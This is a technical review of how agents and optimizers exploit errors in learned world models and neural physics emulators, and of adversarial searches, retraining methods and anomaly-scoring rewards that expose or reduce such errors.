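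Training had three phases. First, a network learned to predict the video from the actions. It then learned to copy the players' actions and predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as collecting wood or crafting a tool. Finally, reinforcement learning improved the copied policy on rollouts inside the network, with the network's game prediction held fixed.

In 1,000 test games of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of games and found a diamond in 0.7 percent. An agent built on a general vision-language model and trained only to copy human actions made the pickaxe in 11 percent. Dreamer 4 also outperformed its policy from before the third phase, and the improvement was larger for harder items. Training inside the model taught skills that worked in the real game, despite any errors the model contained.

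Several design choices probably helped. Every rollout started from a recorded situation. The training objective penalized the policy for departing from the copied one, which kept it near behavior that the data covered. To avoid optimistic predictions, Hafner and colleagues trained the network to predict the game's dynamics from ordinary play, without the extra clips of successful play used to train the policy. A model that mostly sees successful attempts may predict success too often.

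The learning rule also used only whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, not by how much. Hafner and colleagues chose it to balance the different tasks. It should also limit exploitation, since a huge false reward would change the policy no more than a small real one, but this is an inference from the rule, not a result they report.

A person also played inside Dreamer 4's world model and completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in an earlier model named Oasis. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in large structures that nobody had built. But the person was attempting ordinary tasks rather than looking for errors, so the test measures accuracy in normal use and gives little information about the errors an optimizer could find. Dreamer 4's model kept only 9.6 seconds of video in memory, and items in the player's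 inventory sometimes changed over time.

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a video that flows smoothly from frame to frame and one that depicts a consistent world. A video in which an inventory slowly changes can be smooth without being consistent. An agent rewarded for obtaining items could, in principle, earn reward from such changes.

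Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, also trained agents inside a fixed model, using recordings from seven games that generate new levels automatically. They varied the length of the rollouts at random so that the agent could not exploit a known end point. The agents did better on unseen levels than agents trained with existing methods. However, the program revisited starting states where outcomes had been better than the agent predicted. Model errors can also make outcomes better than predicted, so this rule might direct some training toward them.

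### Repairing a model with judgments of realism

*RENEW* (2026) tries to fix the model without collecting new data from the real system. A judge looks at two predicted transitions and picks the more realistic one. If ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the two transitions, the method treats the chance that the judge prefers the first as

1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ₀ − ℓ₁))

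Training adjusts the model so that this formula matches the judge's choices, which makes realistic transitions more probable and unrealistic ones less probable. The judge must choose based on realism rather than success. Someone who wants an agent to get through a maze quickly might prefer a rollout that passes through a wall, and training on that preference would strengthen the error.

Each judgment carries little information. In small puzzle games, a model learning the dynamics from scratch took about a million judgments to become about as accurate as one trained on 1,000 real transitions. RENEW therefore starts with a trained model and collects judgments mostly on states where an ensemble's predictions differ. In the main repair experiment, the models had trained on 500 transitions from a maze and then received 1,600 judgments.

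| Maze size | Transitions correct before repair | After judgments on randomly chosen states | After RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, judgments on randomly chosen states made the model slightly worse, while RENEW reduced its error by about a third.

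The method is meant for human judges, but in these experiments the judge was a program that knew the true dynamics. People would make mistakes that the program did not. The experiments measured the accuracy of transitions, not whether agents trained in the repaired models exploit them less.

The approach has a more basic limit for physics because it relies on people noticing obvious mistakes, such as an object passing through a wall. *RENEW* explicitly leaves out subtler laws, such as those of fluid dynamics. Few people could tell by looking whether a turbulent flow has slightly too much energy. People relying on intuition might also reject a real effect because it looks strange.

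### How prediction errors affect a policy's reward

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, study agents that learn both the dynamics and the reward from data. They prove a bound on how far a policy's predicted total reward can be from its true one. Let ε_d be the largest error in a predicted next state and ε_r the largest error in a predicted reward. The gap is at most

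ε_r / (1 − γ) + ε_d · γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

The stretching factors L_f, L_r and L_π measure the sensitivity of the dynamics, the reward and the policy, respectively.

With γ at 0.9, L_r and L_π at 1, and L_f at 0.5, the bound multiplies the reward error by 10 and the dynamics error by 180. Lowering L_f to 0.25 reduces the multiplier on the dynamics error to about 33. The bound also grows with L_π, which is high when a policy reacts sharply to small changes in the state.

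The bound applies only if γL_f(1 + L_π) is less than 1. In a chaotic system, small differences grow, so L_f is above 1. If L_f is 1.1 and L_π is 0.5, γ must be below about 0.61, which means a planning horizon of less than three steps. Timor and colleagues do not say what happens when the condition fails.

The bound held in all 525 simulated systems tested. In the worst cases, the gap was more than 99.9 percent of what the bound allowed, but it was typically only about 1.5 percent, so the bound is a poor estimate of the error to expect.

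Timor and colleagues also compare random errors in the reward with systematic ones. Random errors that average to zero do not bias the policy's updates, and more rollouts reduce their effect. A systematic error can bias the updates however many rollouts the agent uses. By the same logic, a discovery agent cannot expose an artifact just by repeating a simulation in the same emulator.

### When exploitation stays small

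The main counterevidence comes from *Dream-MPC*, which found only a small gap between predicted and actual rewards on the two-link pendulum task. This version of the planner had no uncertainty penalty, so the penalty can't explain the result. It predicted only 15 steps ahead each time it replanned.

The planner also did little searching. At each step it adjusted five candidate plans once, which took 75 predictions from the world model, while another planner in the same comparison used 120,000. The five plans came from a trained policy, and *Dream-MPC* suggests that staying close to that policy's actions makes the planner less likely to use the model to predict unfamiliar situations.

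The result is for one task, which the agent had not mastered. It averaged 147 out of a possible 1,000 points in the same set of experiments. On a harder task, making a simulated dog run, a related agent overestimated its future rewards early in training and underestimated them by the end. On some other tasks, looking further ahead or optimizing for longer made performance worse, and the paper suggests an inaccurate model may be the cause.

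The dog task also gave some support for using disagreement among value networks as a warning. Episodes in which the five networks disagreed more tended to earn much less reward, with rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93 depending on the planner. Disagreement was less strongly correlated with the actual error in the value estimates, at 0.46 to 0.68.

Exploitation seems to stay small when the agent keeps returning to real data. *Dream-MPC* uses a new observation at every step, and MBPO uses recorded starting states and regular trials in the real environment. Dreamer 4 has no such trials, but it starts from recorded situations and is penalized for departing from human play. The safe horizon in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* supports looking only a short way ahead. These experiments don't show which condition matters most, because the agents also differ in their tasks, models and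 learning rules.

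## How do neural physics emulators fail, and can a search find the failures?

The usual test of a physics emulator is a long rollout from a single starting state. Dai and colleagues ran this test on their turbulence emulator, which has 28 million parameters and was trained on about 1,800 frames from eleven solver runs. Each frame gives the velocity and pressure on a 128×128×128 grid. One emulator step replaces about 31 solver steps and covers a twentieth of a *turnover time*, roughly the time a large eddy takes to rotate once.

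### How a rollout goes wrong

When stirring and viscosity balance on average, the fluid visits only a limited set of velocity fields, called the flow's *attractor*. All the training data come from this set, and errors in a rollout push the emulator's predictions off it. The solver can handle states off the attractor because its equations apply to any incompressible flow.

Dai and colleagues describe three kinds of failure. In one, a *blow-up*, the energy keeps growing. The solver's energy stays between 0.70 and 1.36 times its average, so they count a rollout as failed once its energy rises above 7.4 times its starting value or falls below 1/7.4 of it. In one rollout, the energy was 1.01 times its starting value after 5 steps and 32.6 times after 20.

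In a *freeze*, each prediction is almost a copy of the one before. Real turbulence can't do this, because energy is always passing from large eddies to smaller ones. The solver's velocity field changes by 10 to 25 percent per frame, and Dai and colleagues count a rollout as frozen when the change stays below 3 percent for three steps in a row. Checking only the energy can miss a freeze. A Fourier neural operator, a network that processes a field as a sum of waves, kept the energy of its predicted flow in the accepted range for 408 steps, but the flow had frozen by step 17. By energy, it would have seemed the most stable of the five network designs compared.

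In *statistical drift*, the flow keeps moving and its energy stays plausible, but the mix of large and small eddies becomes wrong. In one emulator, *enstrophy*, which measures how strongly the fluid rotates and depends heavily on small eddies, drifted to twenty times the correct value. Drift may be the hardest of these failures for a discovery agent to recognize, because the flow still looks turbulent.

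### Growth that resembles an instability

Turbulence is chaotic, but its chaos appears to amplify errors too slowly to explain the blow-ups. Dai and colleagues started two solver runs 0.1 percent apart, and the gap took 1.15 turnover times to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). At that rate, the 5 percent error that the emulator makes in one step would grow to about 14 percent in the time the emulator took to fail. By then, the emulator had multiplied the flow's total energy more than sevenfold.

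They also added a small disturbance to a flow state, at 0.1 percent of the size of the velocity field, and measured how much it grew after one step of each system. The growth depends on the disturbance's *direction*, meaning its pattern of velocity changes across the grid. In the worst direction they found for each system, the disturbance grew by a factor of 1.036 in the solver and 2.86 in the emulator. If growth continued at these rates for five steps, the disturbance would reach 1.2 times its original size in the solver and 191 times in the emulator.

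The two worst directions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them, which would be 1 if they were the same and 0 if they were perpendicular, never exceeded 0.004 in absolute value. The emulator was therefore amplifying patterns that its training data had never constrained, rather than exaggerating an instability that the fluid already had.

Such growth could still be mistaken for an instability of the fluid. In a real instability, a small disturbance of a particular shape draws energy from the flow until it changes the flow as a whole. Researchers can look for instabilities by adding disturbances to a simulated flow and finding the one that grows fastest. In this emulator, that search would find a definite shape with a high growth rate, and repeating it from the same state would give the same result. Little else would look wrong at first, since in the rollouts that blew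 up early, fine-grained structures appeared while the large eddies were still in place. Turbulence also amplifies small differences, which could seem to explain the growth.

This resemblance is inferred from the measurements, and nobody tested whether it would fool a researcher. Running the solver with and without the same disturbance should expose the error, since even the worst disturbance found for the solver grew by less than 4 percent in a step.

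An emulator's one-step accuracy is a poor guide to how long it will run before failing. Dai and colleagues compared seven versions of their emulator, trained in different ways. Versions with less amplification in their worst direction tended to last longer, with a rank correlation of −0.93, although they caution that seven versions are too few to establish a law. The version that lasted longest had a one-step validation loss 1.7 times that of the original emulator. Making every prediction exactly incompressible barely helped, delaying one failure from step 13 to step 14.

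### Searching the emulator for weak points

The emulator's weak points differ from the fluid's, so Dai and colleagues searched the emulator itself. Besides the search for violations of energy balance and incompressibility, they ran one for states where the emulator freezes and another for states where it amplifies disturbances.

Let f(x) be the emulator's prediction from state x, let δ be a small alteration to that state, and let ‖·‖ stand for the overall size of a field. The search for frozen states minimizes

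‖f(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖

which is the amount of change the emulator predicts over one step. The search for amplifying states maximizes

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

where g(x) = f(x) − x is the predicted change. A high value means that a slight alteration to the state makes a large difference to what the emulator predicts will happen next.

These scores can be computed with the network alone, so the searches take little compute. Finding all the states and running the solver on them took about as long as two of the 48 passes through the training data. But a high score doesn't prove an error, because the fluid might really be sensitive to that particular alteration. Only running the solver can show whether it is.

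### Training on the solver's answers

Dai and colleagues used the solver to calculate what follows from each altered state, then trained the emulator on the results, a method they call *off-attractor supervision*.

The usual methods of training on altered states skip the extra solver run by keeping the original state's future as the training target. This target is nearly right for fine-grained noise, because viscosity removes most of the noise within a step. But an emulator's own errors are mostly in the large eddies, and one solver step leaves about 94 percent of such an error in place. The target is then wrong by nearly the full size of the error the emulator is supposed to learn to handle.

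The final training set included 242 altered states. Of these, 132 came from the emulator's own rollouts, 66 came from the searches, and the researchers made the other 44 by disturbing training states in directions that the solver either amplifies or strongly damps. The solver ran for four frames from each state.

Median time to failure rose from 21 steps to 721, or from about 1 turnover time to 36. Across five training runs, the result ranged from 705 to 784 steps. None of the four established methods compared lasted longer than 110 steps. An emulator trained on about the same number of new frames from undisturbed flows failed at step 47, so more ordinary data did not have the same effect.

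Removing some of the altered states shows what each source contributed.

| Altered states in training | Step at which energy leaves the accepted range | Step of first failure, counting freezes |
|---|---|---|
| None (one training run) | 13 | 13 |
| From rollouts | 674 | 86 |
| From rollouts and searches | 377 | 139 |
| From rollouts and solver directions | 396 | 396 |
| From searches and solver directions | 54 | 54 |
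| From all three sources | 721 | 721 |

Training on states from its own rollouts stopped the emulator's early blow-ups but left it prone to freezing. A rollout visits only the states the emulator happens to reach. The emulator may fail at other states nearby, and a search can find some of them. The emulators in the table went through different numbers of training stages, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

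Combining states from all three searches also worked better than using states from one. In a smaller experiment, the only altered states in the emulator's training data were 66 from the searches. States from the search for freezing alone made the emulator fail slightly sooner, at step 10 instead of 13. States from either of the other searches delayed failure to step 53, and a mixture of all three kinds delayed it to step 76. Dai and colleagues explain that the states from the freezing search train the emulator to keep moving but do not limit how far it moves.

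Even after the repair, the emulator's error was as large as the flow itself by about step 20. Chaos can't explain this, because two solver runs that start 5 percent apart remain clearly correlated for several turnover times. Over the last third of the first 200 steps, the repaired emulator's enstrophy was 7.4 times the correct value, compared with 932 times for the original. Amplification in the repaired emulator's worst direction fell to 1.01, but it still failed to damp fine-grained disturbances.

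The method also helped in a less turbulent flow, where time to failure rose from 77 steps to 540. It did much less for the Fourier neural operator, which froze at step 35 instead of step 17. All these figures come from rollouts that started from ordinary flow states. A discovery agent that searched the repaired emulator for extreme behavior would test it harder.

### What should a search maximize?

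*Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2025) compares three scores that a search for errors could maximize. Let S(x) be the solver's answer for input x.

- **Output change**, ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, compares the emulator's predictions before and after the alteration.
- **Distance from a fixed answer**, ‖f(x + δ) − S(x)‖, compares the new prediction with the solver's answer for the original input.
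- **Solver mismatch**, ‖f(x + δ) − S(x + δ)‖, compares the emulator and the solver on the same altered input.

The fixed-answer score is common in research on image classifiers, where it makes sense because slightly changing a few pixels in a photograph of a cat doesn't change the correct label. In physics, however, changing the starting state usually changes the correct answer.

Suppose the true system multiplies its input by 10, and the search changes the input from 1 to 1.1, so the correct answer rises from 10 to 11. A perfect emulator predicts 11. Its solver mismatch is 0, but its output change and its distance from the fixed answer of 10 are both 1, even though it made no error. An emulator that predicts 10 for every input has a solver mismatch of 1, but its other two scores are 0 because its output never changes.

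Solver mismatch therefore isolates the emulator's error, at least if the solver is correct. The turbulence study's search for amplifying states is closer to measuring output change, so a real instability could also score highly. This is harmless when the goal is training, because the solver supplies the right answer either way. It would be a problem if someone treated a high score alone as evidence of a discovery or an error.

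Sun tested the scores on emulators for three standard equations: Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional model of fluid motion; Darcy flow, which describes fluid seeping through a porous material; and the Navier–Stokes equations for a two-dimensional fluid. After each search, Sun measured the true error, meaning the difference between the emulator's output and the solver's on the altered input. The table shows the average.

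| Equation and size of the allowed alteration | Search for output change | Search for distance from a fixed answer | Search for solver mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.131 |
| Burgers, 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 |
| Darcy flow, 875 grid cells | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.077 |
| Navier–Stokes, 8 | 65 | 60 | 127 |
| Navier–Stokes, 64 | 191 | 89 | 325 |

For Burgers' equation, allowing an alteration eight times as large did not help the searches that ignored the solver's new answer. They found inputs that changed the prediction, but the solver's answer presumably changed with it. With the same increase, the search for solver mismatch found errors more than five times as large. On Darcy flow, Sun also tried searching for violations of the equation, but the true error stayed at about 0.025 however large the allowed alteration.

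In one Navier–Stokes case, the search for solver mismatch raised the error about 7.6-fold, from 34.82 to 263.9, and the emulator's prediction for the altered flow no longer followed the solver's. Large operational systems have the same weakness. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) found that small changes to the input can make AI weather models forecast extreme events that do not occur.

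Searching for solver mismatch takes a lot of computation because the solver has to run at every step of the search. Sun's strongest version also needs the solver's gradient, which shows how its output would change if the input changed. A 50-step search on one Navier–Stokes input took about seven minutes. Calculating the gradient means storing or recomputing the solver's intermediate states. Storing them takes about 1 gigabyte for a single quantity in the two-dimensional flow, and would take about 250 gigabytes for a three-dimensional flow at the same resolution.

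Sun found that searching for mismatches between emulator and solver produced the most useful training data. The turbulence study by Dai and colleagues seems to contradict this. When they trained on states from a search that maximized the difference between emulator and solver, failure was delayed only to step 45, compared with step 76 for a mixture of searches that did not use the solver.

The solver's gradient may explain part of the difference. Dai and colleagues recalculated the solver's answer at each step of the search but did not use its gradient. In Sun's tests on Burgers' equation, with equal training time, training on the solver-mismatch search gave an average error on unfamiliar inputs of 0.023 with the gradient and 0.040 without it. Training on the output-change search gave 0.043. The studies also had different goals. Sun measured prediction error at a fixed time, while Dai and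 colleagues measured how long a rollout survived. The states with the largest error over one step may not be the ones that make a rollout fail hundreds of steps later.

### Designs that work only in the emulator

The searches so far looked for errors deliberately, but engineers also run into the same errors during *inverse design*. They search for an input that produces a result they want, such as a certain pattern of pressure. A neural emulator makes this convenient because a program can calculate the gradient, which describes how changing each part of the design affects the predicted result, and follow it to improve the whole design. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) warns that accurate predictions are not enough, because the gradients must also reflect how the real system responds to changes in the design.

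Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren (2025), in *Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization*, give an equation for what can go wrong. Let a be a design, u* the desired result, and Δ(a) = S(a) − f(a) the difference between the true result and the emulator's prediction. The design's true squared error is

‖S(a) − u*‖² = ‖f(a) − u*‖² + 2⟨f(a) − u*, Δ(a)⟩ + ‖Δ(a)‖²

The first term on the right is the *fit*, which measures how far the predicted result is from the desired one. The other two terms are the *residual*. The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which for single numbers is ordinary multiplication.

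A search in the emulator uses only the fit. Suppose the desired result is 10 and the emulator predicts 10.1 for some design, but the true result is 13.1. The fit is 0.1² = 0.01, which looks excellent. The residual is 2 × 0.1 × 3 + 3² = 9.6, so the true squared error is 9.61. If the search reduces the fit to zero, the first term of the residual also becomes zero, and the design's true error equals the emulator's error at that point, Δ(a). A perfect score in the emulator therefore gives no information about how good the design is unless something else limits Δ(a).

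Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren tested this on Darcy flow, where the task was to find how permeable a material must be at each point to produce a given pressure field. They trained a Fourier neural operator on 6,000 examples to predict pressure from permeability, then tried several methods of searching for the permeability with it. In one version of the task, permeability could vary continuously.

| Search method | Relative error | Largest error |
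|---|---|---|
| Gradient search from a random start | 0.876 | 757 |
| Gradient search from a generative network's proposal | 0.134 | 9.416 |
| Random sampling guided by the emulator | 0.038 | 0.477 |
| Gradient search restricted to realistic designs | 0.023 | 0.236 |

The gradient search from a random start produced *adversarial examples*, inputs that exploit a network's errors. The emulator was still useful, because the sampling method and the restricted search both found good solutions with an emulator of this kind.

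The restricted search uses a second network that has learned to turn random noise into permeability fields like those in the training data. The program adjusts the noise instead of the field, so it can propose only fields that this second network can produce. If the emulator is accurate on all of those fields, the residual stays small. Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren prove that the loss from using an emulator is at most twice its largest error on those fields, plus a term for how closely the second network can reproduce the best design.

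Starting from a good solution did not prevent an unrestricted gradient search from increasing the error. A generative network's direct proposals had a relative error of 0.037, which rose to 0.134 when the search started from such a proposal and tried to improve it.

In another version of the task, permeability could take only two values. The random-start search did far better there, with a relative error of 0.052, possibly because two-valued fields leave fewer ways to construct a misleading pattern.

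### When gradient search produced good designs

An earlier study, *Physical Design using Differentiable Learned Simulators* by Allen, Lopez-Guevara and colleagues (2022), had a much more encouraging result. They followed gradients through rollouts of up to 300 steps and checked the finished designs in the conventional solver. Their emulators represented a fluid as particles or mesh points that interact with their neighbors.

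In one set of tasks, the program shaped tools to catch or guide a stream of water. Its designs scored 4 to 38 percent better on average than those from a sampling method that used the true solver. The solver could not provide gradients, so the sampling method had to try many designs without knowing which way to change them. In these tasks, the benefit of the emulator's gradients outweighed its errors. The designs improved as the rollouts lengthened to about 225 steps, then began to get worse.

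In another task, the program adjusted a landscape at 625 points to send water in a chosen direction or into separate pools. It also designed a wing cross-section to minimize drag at a fixed lift. The emulator's design had a drag coefficient of 0.01919 when the search used one network and 0.01898 when it averaged the gradients of five, compared with 0.01902 for a specialized aerodynamic program. The search with five networks took about a minute, while the specialized program took 17 minutes.

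Occasionally the error was in the solver. Its particles could get stuck between the segments of a complicated tool. The emulator had trained on simpler scenes where this did not happen, and its particles flowed past the tool more realistically. A search for disagreement between the two would have counted the difference as an emulator error.

More recent work has also produced designs that still perform well when checked in a conventional solver. *Inductively Scalable, Single-Step Neural Surrogates for Wave-Scattering Inverse Problems* (2026) describes lenses that focus waves by varying the refractive index of the material. In one task, the lens had to focus waves on several targets with equal intensity. When both designs were tested in the solver, the relative variation between targets was 0.222 for the lens designed with the neural network and 0.246 for the lens designed with the solver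 itself. Designing with the network was modestly faster, taking 372 seconds of optimization instead of 479.

### What differed

Training data coverage probably explains some of the successes. Allen and colleagues trained the landscape and wing emulators on random variations of the design parameters that the search later adjusted. The water tools are harder to explain this way, because their training scenes contained at most four straight segments, while the finished tools had many joints and curved shapes.

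Allen and colleagues suspect the emulator succeeded because it had learned local rules for collisions. A water particle touches only a small part of a tool at a time, and a short stretch of a curved tool resembles a straight one. A Fourier neural operator instead combines information from the whole field, so an unusual pattern in one place can affect its predictions elsewhere. Allen and colleagues also added noise during training, which they think may have made the gradients smoother.

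Some designs could vary more than others. Ten control points determined the wing's shape, and the program ruled out degenerate shapes such as an infinitely thin wing. In the Darcy flow task, permeability could vary across the whole field. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* notes that describing a design with fewer parameters can make the search more stable. But the number of parameters can't fully explain the results, since the search also succeeded with 625-point landscapes. The Darcy flow and water studies differ in too many ways to attribute their results to any single cause.

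There is more direct evidence for retraining during the search. In *Learning While Searching*, Obeed and Jian (2026) alternated between proposing designs, simulating them and retraining a surrogate on all the results so far. They checked whether each step along the surrogate's gradient reduced the true error. With retraining, 92 percent of steps did so on one test problem and 79 percent on another. Without it, only 47 percent did.

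*Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a larger scale. The researchers trained a surrogate on random detector layouts, then alternated between designing new layouts with it and retraining it. The designs became more sensitive after every round.

Restricting a search to familiar designs keeps the residual small, but for a discovery agent it has the same drawback as halting where an ensemble disagrees. Retraining the emulator during the search also keeps the residual small, but it requires more simulator runs. Obeed and Jian allowed 2,800 runs per target in their main tests. When they designed a radio-frequency filter with a commercial solver, they needed about 1,200 runs to meet the specification, compared with 16,300 for an earlier method that combined a surrogate with a genetic search.

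## Why would a reward for anomalies pay for model error?

A discovery agent needs a score for how unusual each simulated state is. One natural choice is the distance between the emulator's prediction and that of an established law. The meaning of a large distance depends on the source of the emulator's training data.

Let F be the emulator's prediction from some starting state, G the law's prediction as a reference solver calculates it, and W what the real system does. Then

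F − G = (F − W) + (W − G)

Here F − W is the emulator's error about the real system, and W − G is the true departure from the law. A discovery agent looks for a large W − G, but it can calculate only F − G, because nobody knows W until someone runs the experiment.

Suppose the law predicts that a flow will have an energy of 10. If the real energy is also 10 and the emulator predicts 13, the score is 3 and consists entirely of error. If the real energy is 13 and the emulator predicts this correctly, the score is again 3, but it reflects a discovery. If the real energy is 13 but the emulator predicts 10, the score is 0, because the emulator's error of −3 cancels the real departure of 3 from the law.

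An emulator trained only on the solver will tend to miss real departures through this kind of cancellation. A perfect one would score zero everywhere, even where nature breaks the law, so the score ‖F − G‖ measures only model error, meaning the emulator's failure to reproduce the solver. An agent that maximizes this score runs the same search for solver mismatch that Sun used to find an emulator's failures. Unfamiliar behavior that follows from the known equations also scores zero, because F and G match there.

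If the emulator learned from measurements, the score can reflect both the emulator's error and a real discovery. Where measurements are plentiful, the error might be 0.1, and a true departure of 0.5 would stand out. Far from the measurements, the error might be 5, so an agent looking for the highest score would go there.

This follows from the definitions of F, G and W, not from experiments. It shows what the score contains, but not how often the score would mislead an agent in practice.

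### Four ways to score an anomaly

Running the solver on every candidate would give up the emulator's speed, so an agent would probably use a score that needs less compute. To compare four such scores, suppose that an emulator always predicts, from a certain starting state, that a fluid will gain 3 units of energy from nowhere. The solver shows no gain. The studies described here did not test how each score would reward the agent for this artifact, so those rewards are also derived.

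The simplest score measures the violation of a conservation law, as in Dai and colleagues' search for their emulator's weak points. The agent earns 3 on every visit. If all the training data obey the law, the emulator can't have learned a violation from them, so any violation it predicts is an error.

This score also misses artifacts that obey the law. Sun points out that the solver's answer should satisfy the equations, but that a prediction can satisfy them closely and still be wrong. For example, a flow can be physically consistent without following from the given starting state. Many emulators also predict only a final state, so there are no neighboring moments from which to calculate rates of change.

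Another possible score is *surprise*, the error of a second network that learns to predict what the simulator will do next. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) traces this kind of reward to two 1991 papers by Schmidhuber. One used the prediction error itself as the reward, and the other used the drop in error after a training step.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded agents for prediction error alone in 54 environments, mostly video games. In about three quarters of the Atari games, the best version of the agent outscored random play without seeing the score. It tended to avoid dying because death returned it to the start of the game, which it could already predict. When two such agents played Pong against each other, their rallies grew long enough to trigger a fault in the program running the game. The background colors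 began changing at random and the game stopped responding.

Randomness is the known weakness of this reward. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent could never learn to predict the next channel, so it kept earning reward for changing channels and took much longer to learn the way through the maze.

Bhaskara and Wang's remedy is to subtract the error that would remain after unlimited training:

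reward = current error − expected final error

For a random channel, the current and final errors become nearly equal as training proceeds, so the reward approaches zero. For a deterministic event, the final error is zero, so the agent receives the full current error as its reward. In the fluid example, a second network that predicts no energy gain has an error of 3, so the agent receives a reward of 3 until the network learns the artifact. Another network estimates the final error during training. In a small grid world with both random and learnable events, this reward produced a more accurate world model than rewarding raw error did.

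*Ensemble disagreement* works differently because it depends on whether several networks make the same error. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) uses the variance of their predictions as the reward. If the true energy gain is 0 and five emulators predict gains of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the variance is 2.5. If they instead predict 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1, the variance is only 0.005. The agent therefore receives a large reward for an artifact that the emulators disagree about and almost none for one they share.

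Finally, a language model could judge which results are interesting. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, consider direct ratings of interest unreliable, because even human scientists disagree widely about them. Their system measures a change of belief instead. It asks a language model several times whether a hypothesis is true, runs a test, then asks again with the result in view. If k of n answers are "true" before the test and k′ of n after it, the average belief moves from

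(1 + k) / (2 + n) to (1 + k + k′) / (2 + 2n)

A finding counts as surprising if this average reaches or crosses 0.5. Suppose the hypothesis is that the fluid gains energy from nowhere. Before the test, 1 of 10 answers is "true", and afterward all 10 are. The average rises from 0.17 to 0.55, so the artifact counts as a surprising discovery.

Agarwal and colleagues tested their system on 21 real datasets, not on simulator output. Domain experts agreed with the system on 67 percent of the findings it rated surprising. But the system tests each hypothesis by running code on the data it is given. If those data came from the emulator, the code would correctly report an energy gain, and the language model's prior belief in energy conservation would make the result more surprising rather than less credible.

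A single artifact could also earn this reward repeatedly. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) criticizes the system for scoring each hypothesis against beliefs that ignore its earlier discoveries. Experts judged that 29.5 percent of the supposedly surprising hypotheses in neuroscience, and 25 percent in social science, followed from what the system had already found. The paper's solution is to update the beliefs with each result. In a faulty emulator, this would stop the repeated rewards, but only because the language model would then treat the artifact as known.

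### Why repeating the simulation does not help

Scientists usually repeat a surprising result to see whether it was a fluke. A deterministic emulator makes the same prediction every time it starts from the same state, so its artifacts always pass this test. The table compares an artifact with pure noise under each score.

| Score | Pure noise | Repeatable artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of a conservation law | Shrinks when the agent averages repeated runs | Stays the same in every run |
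| Surprise above the expected final error | Close to zero | High until the second network learns it |
| Ensemble disagreement | Falls toward zero with enough data | High if the networks differ, low if they share the error |
| Change in a language model's belief | Fades if a repeated test gives a different result | Persists when the same simulator repeats the test |

The artifact could score the same as a real effect that the emulator predicts correctly. Methods that filter out noise select patterns a network can learn, and an artifact is such a pattern. It may also vary smoothly with the starting state, so an agent could fit a simple formula to it and report a new law.

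Burda and colleagues note that a poor learning method, or a network too limited to represent the dynamics, causes "exactly the same problem" as true randomness. If the second network is weak in either way, a complicated artifact could produce a raw surprise reward indefinitely. Bhaskara and Wang's reward would eventually stop, because in practice its estimate of the final error includes whatever the network cannot learn. But it would also stop for a real effect too complicated for the network.

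### Should uncertainty raise the score or lower it?

The MOPO-style penalties used in offline reinforcement learning lower the score of uncertain states, while rewards for exploration raise it. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, write both as

μ + βσ

where μ is the average of several estimates of a state's value and σ is their spread. They get the estimates from a single world model by using it to look different numbers of steps ahead. A positive β makes the agent seek uncertainty and a negative β makes it avoid uncertainty.

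Suppose a familiar state has an average value of 5 and a spread of 1, while an unfamiliar one has an average of 4 and a spread of 6. With β at 1, the scores are 6 and 10, so the agent chooses the unfamiliar state. With β at −1, they are 4 and −2, and it chooses the familiar one.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual rule for choosing between optimism and pessimism. An agent that can collect more data should be optimistic, because visiting an overrated state will reveal the mistake. An agent with a fixed dataset should be pessimistic, because optimism is "counterproductive" when it leads the agent to rely confidently on actions it has little data on.

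*Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (2021) subtracts the bonus that exploration methods add. Subtracting it from the rewards in the dataset makes little difference, because those actions are all familiar and their bonuses are small. The paper instead subtracts it from the estimated value of the next action, which may not be in the dataset.

A discovery agent in a finished emulator falls between these two cases. Its dataset is fixed, which calls for a penalty, but its purpose is exploration, which calls for a bonus. A large enough penalty keeps the agent where the emulator is reliable, so it may never reach anything new. A bonus sends it to the states where artifacts are most likely.

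Pessimism is not always the better choice, even with fixed data. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) discusses simple problems in which an agent uses old records to pick one of several options. In these problems, optimistic and pessimistic methods have equally good worst-case guarantees, and optimism may do better when the records seldom include the good options. Discovery may well resemble that situation, because a new phenomenon would be rare in the training data, but an optimistic guess about nature still needs to be tested.

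### Why the bonus corrects itself only with real data

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) shows how a bonus for uncertainty can work. The agent trains a world model and an ensemble on the data it has collected so far. Inside the world model, it then learns a policy that seeks states where the ensemble members disagree. It runs this policy in the real environment, adds the results to its data, and repeats the cycle.

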